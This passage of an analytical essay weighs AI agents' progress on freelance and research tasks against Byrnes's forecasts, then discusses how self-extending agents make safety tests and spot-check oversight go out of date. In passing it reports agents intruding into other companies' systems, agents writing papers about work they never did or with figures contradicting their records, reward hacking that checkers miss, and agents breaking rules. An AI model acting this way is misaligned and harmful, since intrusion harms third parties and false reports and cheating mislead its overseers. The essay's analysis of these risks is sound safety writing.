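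The Remote Labor Index is a reasonable test of the first part of this forecast. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in a paper of the same name. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects to a standard that judges rate at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3 per cent, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also gives about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

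"Moderately useful" is too weak a description of a system that matches a professional on two in five paid projects. The phrase was less modest than it sounds, though, because Byrnes's examples included computers, which have changed most office work. The index is also limited as evidence about scope, because a client has already decided what each project should produce, and the score does not show whether the agent had to acquire anything new to finish it. Some projects probably did require that, because freelance work is so varied.

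The exception has mattered more than the forecast, because programmers did turn language models into agents by letting them run commands and training them on long tasks. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 did not have von Neumann's intellect, but they would have badly surprised a forecaster who had relied on GPT-3's good record.

### Fetching AlphaFold and inventing it

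Byrnes still thinks that the most capable AI will be of another kind. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that an intelligence is general because it can work out things it does not know, regardless of how much it already knows. He divides this ability into generating new ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. A healthy science does all three. When an idea turns out to be wrong, the next edition of the textbook leaves it out, and new scientists learn from the corrected version.

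Byrnes argued that language models generate ideas well enough, but that their selections among those ideas do not accumulate. A model may spot a mistake in its own reasoning and repeat it in the next conversation, because its weights have not changed. It can learn only a limited amount in its context, and what it learns in training remains partly tied to what people already know. Byrnes therefore expects future systems to update their weights continually as they work things out, as he believes brains do. He thinks they will resemble MuZero, the DeepMind system that learned to plan without being given the rules, more than they resemble language models.

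Some systems of 2026 already do a little of what Byrnes found missing. MUSE-Autoskill removes stored skills that keep failing, and Cursor keeps retraining Composer on its users' responses. Byrnes also considered context a much worse place to accumulate knowledge than the weights, but Mirtaheri and colleagues found that records kept in the context helped their agent more than weight updates did. Their experiment was small, however. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, even the best agents missed most of the possible gain from experience. Nobody has yet shown an agent building on its own discoveries for years, as a science does, so Byrnes's main claim about language models remains open.

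In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they point out that most tests of progress towards self-improvement use easily verified tasks, on which AI does much better than on open-ended ones.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that the agents in the Princeton experiment with two unpublished papers did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

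Two papers are a small sample, but a larger test had a similar outcome. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes follow-up research that scientists at US national laboratories had in mind but had not published, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each scientist listed the conditions that a follow-up paper must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. That standard is strict, and a good paper might miss one condition. The 114 papers that failed an integrity check are harder to excuse. They failed most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

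Agents do better at long, messy work when the goal is clear. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some login details were stored.

The division between verifiable and open-ended tasks does not explain everything. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks that involved running trained models, although code is usually among the easier things to check. By contrast, scores on the Remote Labor Index rose very fast, although the quality of freelance work is often a matter of judgement. Freelance projects do come with a brief,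 so an agent may cope without an automatic check as long as somebody has told it what a good result would be.

An agent that fetches AlphaFold has a brief and can check the program's predictions against proteins whose shapes scientists have measured. An agent that set out to invent AlphaFold could use the same check, but it would also need an idea that was not in any paper. Owen and Bye's test posed a similar problem on a smaller scale, and the agents fell far short of the human technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Like Byrnes's general system, agents can now often fetch a tool like AlphaFold when it exists, but they have so far done badly at inventing one when it doesn't.

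### When the tested system is no longer the same

Self-extension also makes safety tests go out of date. Suppose evaluators approve an agent that can read a company's email and write files. The agent later installs a payment program to settle one invoice. A forged email could now cost the company money, which was impossible during the evaluation. The payment program may be safe on its own but risky when combined with email access. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs that could interact badly, and each new tool adds at least 20 more.

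Drexler's scheme deals with this by separating development from use. He argues that stable products made for a specific purpose are well suited to extensive testing before anyone relies on them. An agent that installs a program in the middle of a task skips that testing unless the scaffold makes it stop and ask. Such a rule is easy to write for new software but harder to apply to skills, because agents write so many of them and most look like harmless notes.

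Byrnes worries more about changes in the learner itself. A system that keeps learning as it works thinks of new plans and comes to see its situation differently, so its good intentions may not last, and nothing outside the system marks the change. Spot checks also become less useful. Suppose an AI has spent six months working out a new company's strategy. Each decision rests on what it learned in that time, and an overseer can't judge even one without that knowledge. Checking one decision in a thousand might then take almost as much work as checking them all. This is less of a problem with today's agents because much of what they learn is stored in files that people can read, though few people would read a library of a thousand tools.

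Byrnes also gives a reason to doubt that the good conduct of current models will last. He thinks they behave well mostly because they learned from human text, in which kindness is usually sincere. In a partly invented illustration, he supposes that a network with random weights has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a certain difficult proof. Learning to predict text raises the chance to 0.1 per cent, a factor of 10⁴⁷, and all later training raises it to 30 per cent, a factor of 300. These proportions are guesses. But reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards success however the model achieves it, including by cheating that the checker misses. Byrnes argues that the more a model's abilities come from this kind of training, the less anyone should rely on the conduct it learned from text. Rank and colleagues found that agents training other models broke rules, which is consistent with this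 worry, but the finding does not show why they did so.

The direct evidence on whether good conduct carries over is mixed, and two of the main sources come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the choice oneself. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. But Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

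These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can generalise well beyond its examples, while Lindsey described what often happens. One experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* illustrates Lindsey's point, because training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Lindsey's judgement is broader and more recent, so it seems the better guide to what to expect by default. Neither source reports on agents that added to their own abilities after training. For such agents, the contrast between the two kinds of training is probably the most useful result, because nobody can train an agent on examples of situations that will arise only from tools it has yet to find.
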